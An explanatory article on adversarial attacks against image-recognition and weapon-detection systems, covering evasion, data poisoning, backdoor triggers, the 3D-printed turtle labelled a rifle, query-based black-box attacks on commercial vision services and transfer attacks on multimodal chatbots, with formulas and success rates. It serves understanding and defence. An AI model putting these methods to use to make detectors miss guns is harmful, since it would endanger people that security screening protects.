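# How image recognition systems can be made to miss or mislabel firearms and other security-relevant objects

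## How image recognition finds a gun, and how its answer can be changed

Image recognition software names what a picture contains. In security work it looks for guns in surveillance footage, knives in X-ray images of baggage, and people, vehicles or weapons in photograph collections too large to sort by hand. Most such software now relies on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical weights that an automatic procedure has adjusted on example images. Like any detector, these systems make mistakes, but someone can also cause mistakes deliberately by altering the image, or the examples from which the system learned, so that it overlooks or misnames one chosen kind of object and works normally on everything else.

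On a school or office campus, the software is the first step in raising an alarm about a gun. Omnilert, a company that sells gun detection for existing cameras, describes a program that scans video for shapes, contours and context consistent with someone brandishing a firearm, and sends any match to a human reviewer as a snapshot. The trade magazine Campus Security Today (2026) reports that alerts can then go to school officers' phones and two-way radios, and that the system can start public announcements or a lockdown. The reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but can't correct a missed detection, because the software sends no snapshot when it fails to detect a gun.

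### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A greyscale image 100 pixels wide and 100 high has 10,000 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image of the same size has three times as many. A classifier takes these numbers and returns one label for the whole image.

An image recognition system processes a picture in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the same small set of weights slides across the whole picture, so an edge produces the same response wherever it lies. Later layers combine these responses, and the last one gives a score for every class the system can assign. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power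 of each score and dividing each result by their total. With only two classes, scores of 3.0 for "rifle" and 2.5 for "umbrella" give probabilities of 62 and 38 per cent. The system labels the image "rifle" because that score is higher by 0.5.

Training sets the network's weights. It runs correctly labeled images through the network, measures the error, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because training only reduces error on these images, a network can score well by using textures or backgrounds that happen to appear with rifles in the examples, instead of a barrel, stock and trigger.

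With the weights held fixed, the same calculation also shows, for every *pixel*, whether a small increase in its value would raise or lower the error.

### Boxes, confidence and the reporting threshold

A gun rarely fills a security camera's frame, so surveillance systems mostly use object detectors, which locate objects as well as label them. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the output as a list of boxes, each with a position, height, width and class label. Many detectors add a confidence score for each class and an "objectness" score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object. Some detectors predict boxes and labels in one pass, while others first propose regions that may contain an object, then refine and label them. Many produce several overlapping boxes for one object and discard the duplicates.

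The system then reports only the remaining detections whose confidence meets a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and a pistol receives a confidence of 0.72, the system reports it. If something lowers the confidence to 0.55, the system misses the pistol, even though "pistol" may still be its best guess for that box.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would make the system report the pistol again, along with every phone and umbrella that scores above 0.5. These false alarms matter more when the system checks more images. Omnilert advertises that one person can monitor "10 or even 10,000 cameras" at once. Suppose that software checks one frame a second from each of 10,000 cameras and wrongly reports a gun in one frame per million. It would check 864 million frames a day and raise 864 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds. False alarms push operators towards a higher threshold, which means an attacker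 doesn't have to lower a real gun's score as much to make the system miss it.

A detector can also draw a box around a gun but label it as something else. Nguyen and colleagues call this miscategorization. They call the disappearance of a box "object vanishing" and the appearance of a box around something that does not exist "object fabrication". A system that raises an alarm only for firearms will raise none for a rifle labelled "umbrella" or a rifle with no box. However, the wrong label stays in the records, where a later check may find it, and a human operator whose screen shows every box may notice that the "umbrella" looks like a gun.

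### Accident and interference

A detector can miss a gun without anyone interfering. Poor light, a hand over the grip, or a type of pistol that was rare in the training images can each push the detector's confidence below the threshold. The SecurityInfoWatch trade article *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* treats false alarms and missed threats as reasons to combine the software with human judgment. In manipulation, someone causes the failure deliberately. They can repeat it on demand and limit it to one class of object, so a good average score on ordinary test images is little evidence that the detector will resist it. A detector that misses one gun in a hundred by chance poses a different risk if an opponent knows how to cause that miss.

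An opponent can act during training or during deployment, when the finished model receives new images. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes these two stages in its classification of attacks on machine learning.

Once a model is deployed, the attacker changes its input, not the model itself. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. NIST calls the use of one "evasion".

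In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or modifies training examples. The simplest method is to mislabel them, for instance by labeling pictures of rifles as something else, but NIST also describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker doesn't control the labels. The resulting model is itself faulty, so nobody has to alter the scene later. A supplier with access to the model can change its weights directly instead of tampering with the data.

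A backdoor attack involves both training and later use. The attacker builds in a hidden behaviour that only a trigger, such as a particular pattern, activates, and later puts that trigger in front of the camera. For example, a detector can be trained to overlook an object when the trigger is present. Tests without the trigger don't reveal this behaviour. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input, although someone who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor. Needing access at both stages makes these attacks harder to arrange than evasion. They also make the origin of a model and its training images a security question.

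In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and observe the outputs. Attacks between the two are usually called gray-box. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks mainly a way to test a system against the worst case. Keeping a model's internals secret protects it less than it seems to, because an attacker can build a substitute model, make adversarial examples against it, and hope they also work on the original, which is called transfer.

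A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label. For a smuggler, almost any label other than "gun" would do. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless count vanishing attacks, which make the system miss an object, as targeted, because the attacker has chosen the label "background".

### The discovery of adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier return a label of their choosing, while keeping pixel values in the valid range. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a series of pictures "ostrich" after changes that a person could hardly see, though it had labelled the originals correctly.

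A second experiment is closer to the problem of a missed weapon. The team built a recogniser only to detect whether an image contained a car. It correctly recognised randomly chosen pictures of cars, but no longer recognised them after the team altered them faintly.

In tests with handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51 per cent of the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable. Calculated changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero, so noise alone does not explain the errors. Robustness to grain, blur and bad weather is therefore poor evidence of robustness to deliberate attack.

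Changes made to fool one network could also fool another trained on different images. The researchers split the training digits into halves, trained a network on each, and made adversarial examples using the first network. At the smallest strength that fooled the first network, the second got only 5.9 per cent wrong. When the researchers made the changes about two-thirds stronger, the second network's error rate rose to 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same strength.

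Szegedy and colleagues could not explain why adversarial examples exist. They suggested that these examples might be extremely rare but so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image, just as there is a rational number near every real number.

### Why tiny changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed something simpler in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They began with a model that has no layers, only a weighted sum of the pixels.

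Take the 10,000-pixel grey image and a score that is positive for "rifle" and negative for "umbrella". Each pixel has a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the score for this image is 0.5. Now move every pixel by 0.01, up where lowering the score requires up and down where it requires down. That is about two and a half of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file stores brightness. Each pixel shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is nothing. But all 10,000 shifts point the same way:

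10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

The score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so the label becomes "umbrella". A change half as large, 0.005 per pixel, would have brought the score to 0, where the two labels tie.

The example also shows why random noise has so little effect. If every pixel moves by the same 0.01 but in a random direction, the shifts mostly cancel. Their typical total is the square root of 10,000, or 100, times 0.0001, which is 0.01. The coordinated change has a hundred times the effect, though the two look about equally faint to a person.

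In general, the worst-case shift is the step per pixel, times the average size of a weight, times the number of pixels. The shift can therefore grow with the number of pixels even if the weights get smaller. If the picture grows to 40,000 pixels and the weights halve to 0.005, their combined length (the square root of the sum of their squares) stays the same, but the shift still doubles, to 2.0.

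Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on the ordinary digits and 99 per cent on the altered ones. The step was a quarter of the brightness range, much larger than in the example above, but people could still read the digits.

### How far the sum carries over to deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network, though not a weighted sum, behaves enough like one to be attacked as one, because designers choose components that respond almost linearly to make training easier. Their attack treats the network as linear around the given image. It calculates once which direction of change is harmful for each pixel, then takes one step. On one multi-layer digit classifier, it produced an error rate of 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in the wrong answers.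 They did not claim that linearity explained every mistake or every case of transfer.

The assumption is not literally true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a way to compute a network's exact behaviour along the line from an image to its altered copy. The slope would be constant along that line if the network were linear there, but it changed many times, typically more often than along a line in a random direction. The slope at the original image was also a poor guide to the slopes further along, with an average error above 250 per cent. Networks trained to resist attack were more linear than ordinary ones, which counts against the view that networks fail because they are too linear. However, a linear network can still be hard to fool if its slope is gentle, because the damage in the sum above grows with the size of the weights.

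A recent proof supports a milder version of the idea. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, show that in convolutional networks with random weights, the output is usually close to zero, its slope is not small, and the slope hardly changes within a short distance of the image. A small change to the image in the downhill direction therefore pushes the output past zero and flips the answer, with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The theorem covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth internal functions, so it shows that the weakness can arise without training, but it does not describe a working gun detector.

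Measurements on trained networks also suggest that the number of dimensions matters. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) prepared the same photographs at four resolutions and trained 192 networks, each on a single resolution. Attacks needed a smaller change per pixel at higher resolutions. In one classifier of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change fell about tenfold from the lowest resolution to the highest. Forcing a particular wrong label required only a slightly larger change than forcing any wrong label, and the difference shrank as resolution rose. A sharper camera may reduce a detector's ordinary errors, but on this evidence it does not make deliberate ones harder to cause. The team leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of images or the design of the networks.

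There is less support for the idea that the images that fool a network are scattered, isolated points. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far 100 test images lay from the boundary at which the label changes. For an ordinary network, they found 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which a hardly visible change was enough to reach the boundary. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from altered images with their correct labels, moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it.

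Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a reason why an image can seemingly be altered to receive any wrong label. For small colour images, each made up of 3,072 numbers, they estimate that the inputs a network confidently assigns to one class spread across about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of that class vary along roughly 20. The network's region for each class is therefore so large that it passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attack better, but even the most robust had regions with far more dimensions than real photographs. Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem after more than a decade of work.

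The arithmetic is exact for a weighted sum but only approximate for a deep network, where the slope changes as the image changes. Even so, many changes too small to notice can act together on a deep network. This matters for security because an attacker who can calculate or guess the direction of those changes can keep each one very small.

Nearly all these experiments altered image files, which a person walking past a camera does not control. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) explains that imperceptible changes fade quickly under real imaging conditions, because printing loses fine detail and light, angle and distance keep changing. Physical attacks therefore use visible patterns designed to work across many views. A printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle was an early demonstration that such a pattern could still work when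 photographed.

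## A printed turtle that a classifier called a rifle

In October 2017 four researchers at MIT, Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, presented a 3D-printed toy turtle that Google's image classifier InceptionV3 labelled "rifle" in most photographs. It was shaped like a turtle, but the colouring of its surface caused the error. They made it in response to a dispute that had begun that summer over whether adversarial examples mattered at all in the physical world.

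### Move the camera and the effect disappears

Early tests gave mixed results on whether altered images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to an Inception classifier. They then measured how many of the images that had fooled the classifier as files were labelled correctly as photographs. With the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, at the greatest strength they photographed, only 12.5 per cent were. With an attack that takes many small steps towards the least likely label, 72 per cent were. The second attack's changes were fainter and depended on exact pixel values, which printing and photography disturb. The team also photographed the pages roughly head-on, an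 angle that security cameras seldom get.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered pictures of stop signs, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran an object detector called YOLO on the photographs. For one of their three attacks, 32 per cent of the altered signs became detectable again at 0.5 metres and 86 per cent at 1.5 metres. They concluded that a passing car would misread such a sign only briefly, and asked whether anyone could build an adversarial example that worked under many or most viewing conditions. If not, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

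The experiment was rough. At a metre and a half, the detector found only 28 per cent of the *unaltered* prints, and one attack on a separate sign classifier worked better from further away. But the basic observation was right, and *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) confirmed it within days. InceptionV3 had labelled an altered photograph of a cat "desktop computer", but the label went back to "tabby cat" when Athalye enlarged the image by 0.2 per cent. Athalye disputed only the conclusion. Ordinary attacks fail at other sizes and angles because they are calculated for one exact image, and an attack calculated for many views might do better.

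### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave the method its name, expectation over transformation. The expanded version of the paper, by the four MIT researchers, added the printed objects. For a flat image, the attacker looks for the altered image x̂ that solves this problem:

maximise E[ log P(ŷ | t(x̂)) ], with t drawn at random from T,

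subject to |x̂ − x| ≤ ε at every pixel

x is the original image, x̂ is the altered image, and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. A transformation t is one change of view, such as a slight rotation combined with dimmer light, and t(x̂) is the altered image after that change. T is the range of transformations and their probabilities, and E is the average over T. P(ŷ | t(x̂)) is the probability that the classifier gives the wanted label for the transformed image. ε limits how much any pixel may change, so that a person still recognises the original. Without t and the average, the formula describes an ordinary single-view attack.

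The program can't average over infinitely many views, so it uses a random sample. At each step it picks some transformations at random, calculates for each one how every pixel should change to make the target label more likely, averages those changes, and adjusts the image slightly in that direction. It then repeats the process with a new sample.

Averaging over views favours patterns that work from many angles. Suppose one pattern raises the log-probability of "rifle" by 4 in one of ten views and has no effect in the others, so its average gain is 0.4. A second pattern raises it by only 1, but in all ten views, so its average gain is 1. An attack optimised for the first view alone would select the first pattern, which fails as soon as the camera moves, while the averaged attack selects the second. Using the logarithm also favours consistency, because it gives more weight to improvements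 in views where the attack is failing. Raising the probability from 1 to 10 per cent adds 2.3 to that view's log-probability, while raising it from 50 to 100 per cent adds only 0.7.

Random sampling matters as well as averaging. Athalye and Sutskever tried to make a classifier label a picture of a cat "oil filter" at every magnification from one to five. An ordinary attack worked only at the original size, and an attack averaged over five fixed magnifications worked at those five but failed in between. Only the version that sampled the whole range worked throughout it. A pattern optimized over a fixed list of views can end up fitting only those views, whereas one optimized over fresh random views each time has to rely on something that neighbouring views share. A real photograph will share it too, although it matches none of the simulated views exactly.

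For a solid object, the transformation t must also turn the surface colours, which the attacker controls, into the picture the classifier receives. The team used graphics software that draws the object from a random viewpoint and can calculate how each spot of surface colour affects the picture. They also varied the lighting and added camera noise. Their printer reproduced colours badly, so they treated its errors as another random transformation instead of trying to correct them.

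They described all this as a crude approximation of printing and photography, but it worked well enough. The pattern is not guaranteed to work from views outside the range the attacker chose, and that range can't be unlimited. If T includes replacing every pixel with a random value, for example, no pattern survives. The attack also fails if ε is too low, so there is a trade-off between how many views a pattern must cover and how inconspicuous it can be.

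### What the classifier answered

This was a white-box attack on a model with about a thousand everyday labels. The researchers picked a random wrong label for each of 1,000 flat images, altered the images, and tested them under random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label in 96.4 per cent of the views. For 200 simulated solid objects, each rendered from 100 viewpoints, the average was 83.4 per cent.

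Then they printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. The second object, a baseball designed to be labelled "espresso", received that label in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31 and the correct label in 10.

These figures are lower than the publicity suggested. labsix's announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), describes a turtle that the software classifies as a rifle "at every viewpoint", but 18 of the 100 photographs did not get that label. The photographers also chose their viewpoints by walking round the objects and moving them, so the 100 pictures are not a random sample. Two objects are too few to show why the baseball was harder.

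A security system that sounded an alarm for any kind of gun, though, would probably have sounded it for more than 82 of the turtle photographs. When the classifier didn't choose the intended label, it usually chose a related one rather than the true one. After "rifle", its most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and it often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery".

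The classifier's answers raise the question of whether the turtle's pattern resembles a rifle in some way. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people views of 106 of the turtle team's simulated objects and asked them to guess which of two labels the machine had chosen. They found that 83 per cent of participants did better than chance. However, the classifier had been especially confident about these objects, and participants only had to choose between its label and a random one. A later reanalysis, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and classifiers across Zhou and Firestone's experiments was low and variable, and attributed much of it to a subset of images where superficial features ruled out the other answers. Both results bear on whether a person looking at the screen might notice something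 odd about an object's surface, but neither suggests that a guard would mistake the turtle for a gun.

### How much of this carries over to a security camera

The team drew the label "rifle" at random. That counts in the method's favour, since nobody chose a label that would be easy to produce from a turtle. It also means that the most quoted detail of the experiment was a matter of chance, and the label could have been a harmless object such as a teapot.

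The error is also less dangerous than missing a real weapon. A toy mistaken for a rifle causes a false alarm, which a human reviewer can dismiss. Someone could use such objects to waste a reviewer's time or discredit the system, but not to get a weapon past it.

Access to the model mattered a great deal. In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier technique that alters a simulated object's surface directly. It produced the chosen label 99.9 per cent of the time on the model used to make the objects, but only 0.8 to 8.7 per cent of the time on ten other classifiers. Their own technique, which changes a compact neural description of the object instead of thousands of separate surface points, raised that range to between 52 and 89 per cent. They also printed 20 objects and filmed each one from all sides.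 The classifier gave the chosen label in 76 to 92 per cent of the frames, depending on the background and the model, but these were the models they had used to design the objects. Keeping a model's internals secret was a fair defence against the older technique and is a weaker one now, and some attacks work only by querying a commercial service.

InceptionV3 was also a classifier, not an object detector, and Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017) that this difference was decisive. They ran two standard detectors on images and videos of signs that another team had used to fool classifiers. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The earlier attack had used pictures cropped closely to the sign, but a detector has to draw its own box around the sign and never places it perfectly,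 so the pattern is shifted and rescaled by the time the detector labels it. The group said that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, but did not claim that it was impossible.

An attacker can, however, treat a misplaced box as one more transformation and average over it like the rest. In simulation, a detector gave the objects made by Huang and colleagues the chosen label in 77 per cent of views, on a plain white background. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that printed patterns on clothing have since defeated person detectors, including ones with added defences.

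### Whether a gun could read as something harmless

The formula is the same if x is a picture of a gun and ŷ is a harmless label. Hiding a gun requires even less, because any wrong label will do. MIT CSAIL's *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, the laboratory's own statement on the work, said that the team could make a network think "that a gun is no longer a gun". It describes only a turtle and a baseball, so the claim about guns was an inference from the method.

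The inference is reasonable, but the formula allows a solution without guaranteeing one. The attacker still has to find a pattern that fits on the object and outweighs its shape in every likely view. *Targeted Adversarial Camouflage Texture for Fooling Object Detectors via Native Supervision Redirection* (Di, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to the security case, because it starts with an object that a watcher wants to find. The researchers designed surface patterns to make detectors label a car as a person, a bird or a traffic light. In simulation, across seven detectors, the "person" pattern produced that label for 52 per cent of the cars that the detectors located, and the "bird" pattern for 33 per cent.

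Printed patterns on model cars gave very uneven results. From the steepest angle, one detector labelled the car with the "person" pattern as a person 89 per cent of the time. The patterns were much less effective from low angles, where the wheels and windows are visible. With the "bird" pattern, another detector labelled under 5 per cent of the cars it located as birds, but in 48 per cent of all test images it either answered "bird" or missed the car entirely. Di and colleagues think that printing and photography blur the fine detail on which the "bird" label depends. The pattern rarely produced the intended label but still disrupted detection, which is enough for someone hiding an object. Cars have a large surface to colour, so these rates are weak evidence of what a pattern could do on a pistol half covered by a hand.

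MIT CSAIL also cautioned in 2017 that it knew of no evidence that anyone was using such objects, that 3D printing was slow and expensive, and that airport scanners use X-rays. An X-ray image depends on how much radiation a material absorbs, so a pattern of surface colours would not show up in it.

Randomly resizing or rotating each picture before the classifier labels it tends to stop a single-view attack, but this defence fails because an attacker can add those random changes to T. The turtle's makers pointed this out, and Athalye and others later broke several published defences that way. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) records that researchers defeated a group of defences accepted for one major 2018 conference shortly after the acceptance decisions.

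Fooling a system is harder when it has more views of the same object, because the attack has to succeed in nearly all of them. Suppose software recognises a disguised object in only 2 per cent of pictures, the rate at which InceptionV3 recognised the turtle, and a camera takes 60 pictures of it. If the pictures were independent, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 per cent. At 10 per cent, the rate for the baseball, it would be more than 99 per cent. Neighbouring video frames look much alike, so the real chance from one camera is lower, and a second camera at a different angle adds more than extra frames from the first. A system that reduces false alarms by waiting for several detections in a row gives up part of this protection.

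## Rifles labelled as a helicopter by a commercial image service

The turtle's makers could calculate how each spot of colour affected InceptionV3 because they had its weights. Two months later three of them, joined by Jessy Lin, attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service for which they could see only the output. The service returns up to ten labels for each picture a customer submits, with scores that are not probabilities, and Google does not publish the full list of possible labels.

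Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, began with a photograph of rifles that the service labelled correctly, including as "weapon" and "firearm". Using only the service's output as a guide, they altered the file until the gun label disappeared. The helicopter label comes from a press report, *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns* (Morris, 2017), which said the service labelled the altered picture of four guns as probably a helicopter.

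At each step, the attack lowered the score of whichever gun-related label ranked highest and let any other label take its place, so "helicopter" was not chosen in advance. The attack was untargeted but demanding, because a filter that blocks any picture with a gun label would still block the photograph if "rifle" disappeared and "firearm" remained. The team showed this on a single photograph, so the result does not give a success rate.

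The rifle picture appears only in that preprint, dated 19 December 2017. The conference version, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), instead shows a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog", the label the team had chosen beforehand. "Dog" came first with a score of 91 per cent, but the list still included "snow", "winter" and "ice" lower down.

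Each colour value could change by up to a tenth of its range, ten times the step in the earlier example with 10,000 grey pixels. That is a fairly loose limit, although Morris calls the changes imperceptible. Morris also pointed out that the trick depends on altering a flat digital image. It is therefore less of a threat to a camera at a door than to systems that receive files from people with a reason to deceive them, such as upload filters or software that sorts the pictures on a seized computer. Engstrom told IEEE Spectrum that there had been no notable incidents so far.

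### Estimating the gradient from queries

To lower a score efficiently, an attacker needs the gradient, which lists how steeply the score changes with each pixel value. Without the model's weights, the attacker can't calculate the gradient, and the obvious way to estimate it is to change one value, resubmit the picture and compare the scores. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 values. Trying each one slightly higher and slightly lower takes 536,406 queries and gives the direction of only one step.

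The LabSix method changes every pixel at once, in a random pattern. It submits the picture with the pattern added, then with the same pattern subtracted, and multiplies the pattern by the difference in score. Averaging over many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient:

gradient ≈ average of u × [S(x + σu) − S(x − σu)] / 2σ

Here x is the picture, u is a random pattern, S is the score, and σ is a small number that keeps the pattern faint.

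Suppose a picture has only two pixels, whose true slopes are 3 and −1. The pattern (+1, +1) changes the score at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2, so it contributes (2, 2). The pattern (+1, −1) changes it at a rate of 3 + 1 = 4, so it contributes (4, −4). The average is (3, −1), which matches the true slopes. Using four queries for two pixels saves nothing, but in a large picture the attacker can stop after a few dozen queries and accept a rough estimate.

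A rough answer is enough because small changes add up. In the 10,000-pixel example, a change that moves 60 per cent of the pixels the right way and 40 per cent the wrong way keeps a fifth of the full effect, which is still 20 times the typical effect of random noise. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that getting the direction right for the most influential 20 to 30 per cent of values is enough to fool a classifier more than 70 per cent of the time.

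### When the service shows only its top labels

"Dog" was not among the labels returned for the original picture of the skiers, so the attacker could not see its score or measure how changes to the pixels affected it. LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) describes the solution, which is to start from a photograph of a dog and gradually turn it into the skiers. The program moves the picture a little closer to the skiers, but only as far as "dog" stays on the list, so that its score remains visible. It then adjusts the pixels to raise that score again, and repeats both steps.

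Hiding the rifles did not require this indirect method, because the gun labels were on the list from the start and their scores showed at once whether a change had helped. When a service reports only its top labels, an attacker still gets the information needed to remove the correct label, but not enough to reach a chosen wrong one directly.

Some services give labels without scores. For these, Ilyas and colleagues made a substitute score by adding random noise to many copies of the picture and counting how often the service returned the wanted label. Noise often changes the label of a picture near the edge of the region for "dog", but not of one well inside it.

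They tested all three methods on InceptionV3, using only the outputs that each setting allows. Each colour value could change by up to a twentieth of its range, and the program picked the target labels at random. The first two rows of the table cover 1,000 pictures each, and the last row covers 100.

| What the attacker sees | Success in forcing the chosen label | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
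| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | about 2.7 million |

With the scores withheld, the attack needed over 200 times as many queries but still succeeded. The paper quotes a price of $2.40 per thousand queries at Clarifai, another image service. At that rate the median attack would cost about $28 with all scores visible and about $6,500 with labels alone.

The 2017 preprint also combined the method with expectation over transformation, so that ten altered pictures would keep their false labels when rotated by up to 30 degrees. The labels held in 95.7 per cent of views, but each picture took an average of 3.78 million queries to make, compared with 24,780 for one that only had to work in a fixed position.

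### Fewer queries, easier goals

An attacker can avoid most queries to the target service by first developing the altered images on other models. Early attempts at this were unreliable when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues cite one against Clarifai in which only 18 per cent of the targeted examples transferred.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) combined the two approaches. Its program alters a picture to fool 20 public classifiers as a group. If the altered picture does not fool the service, the program changes how much each classifier counts, makes a new version and tries again. It therefore searches over 20 numbers, one for each classifier, instead of a quarter of a million. On Google Cloud Vision, it changed the top label for 91 of 100 pictures, using an average of 2.9 queries per picture.

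The figures of 11,550 queries and three are not directly comparable, because Cai and colleagues counted any change of the top label as a success, even if a rifle went from "firearm" to "weapon". They also forced chosen labels in about two or three queries on three other classifiers, but those were trained on the same public image collection as the 20 surrogates. When they attacked a network of an unusual design using labels alone, their success rate reached only 63 per cent. The method needs a varied set of similar models, which exists for everyday photographs. Cai and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation for other tasks, and it may give specialised detectors some protection.

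More recent attacks need few queries even without scores. Liu and colleagues tested the services of Google, Imagga, Tencent and Baidu, allowing the same amount of change per colour value as LabSix had on InceptionV3. One version of their attack produced a wrong label for all the pictures at Google and Imagga, 90 per cent at Baidu and 75 per cent at Tencent, in each case with about 20 queries on average. These attacks were untargeted as well, but they show that Google's service was still easy to mislead eight years after the rifle photograph. *GreedyPixel* (2025) changed fewer than 50 pixels per picture. Within 400 queries it lowered the confidence of Google's and Amazon's services in the correct label, sometimes to zero, but it gives only examples of this and no success rate for either service.

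### Models that describe pictures in words

Multimodal models, chatbots that accept images as well as text, have no fixed list of labels, and a company can ask one in plain language whether a picture shows a weapon. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked eleven commercial multimodal models by transfer alone. They used several openly available image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for a language model. They altered each picture until these encoders produced nearly the same numbers for it as for a chosen target picture. They then gave the altered picture to the commercial models and asked for a description.

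In tests on 1,000 pairs of pictures in August 2026, the attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash, 76 per cent on Claude Opus 5 and between 56 and 61 per cent on three versions of GPT-5.6. Making the pictures required no queries to these models. The altered pictures also work outside the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows three commercial chatbots, used in ordinary browser windows, describing a panda as a dog and a pizza as elephants.

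Success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. Jia and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, compare the description of the altered picture with that of the target picture, and counted a similarity of 0.5 out of 1 as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also gives results for a threshold of 0.9, at which its own attack, tested on slightly older models, succeeded only 3 to 15 per cent of the time. So the altered pictures often shift a description towards that of the target but seldom produce a close match. Meeting either threshold does not prove that the model missed the original object, because the comparison does not check whether the description still mentions it, as "a dog beside a rifle" would.

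Newer models do not reliably resist attacks better than older ones. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the GPT-5.6 models were harder to fool than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 was harder to fool than Opus 4.8, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to fool than Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reported an attack success rate of 69.2 per cent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent on Claude 4.7. But in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), small GPT-5-series models resisted better than small GPT-4.1 models.

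Cleaning the picture before the model receives it makes the attack somewhat less effective. On a smaller set of pairs and six commercial models, the attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time without cleaning and 80.3 per cent after ordinary JPEG compression. The best of six cleaning methods, a network trained to remove adversarial changes, reduced the rate to 58.7 per cent.

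### Weapons and drugs in forensic images

Unlike these tests, *Adversarially Resilient Multi-Label Object Detection* (Rzayeva, Tazhibayeva and Wang, 2025), a study from Astana IT University and Birmingham City University, used software built to find contraband. The team collected 13,556 forensic images and trained two classifiers, ViT B16 and EfficientNetV2-L, and an object detector, YOLO12, to flag weapons, drugs, nudity and violence, or to mark an image as benign. They then attacked the models with ten steps of projected gradient descent, which takes small harmful steps and trims the result after each one to keep the total change within a limit.

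| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT B16 | 93.5% | 81.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 92.8% | 79.5% |
| YOLO12 | 84.0% | 68.0% |
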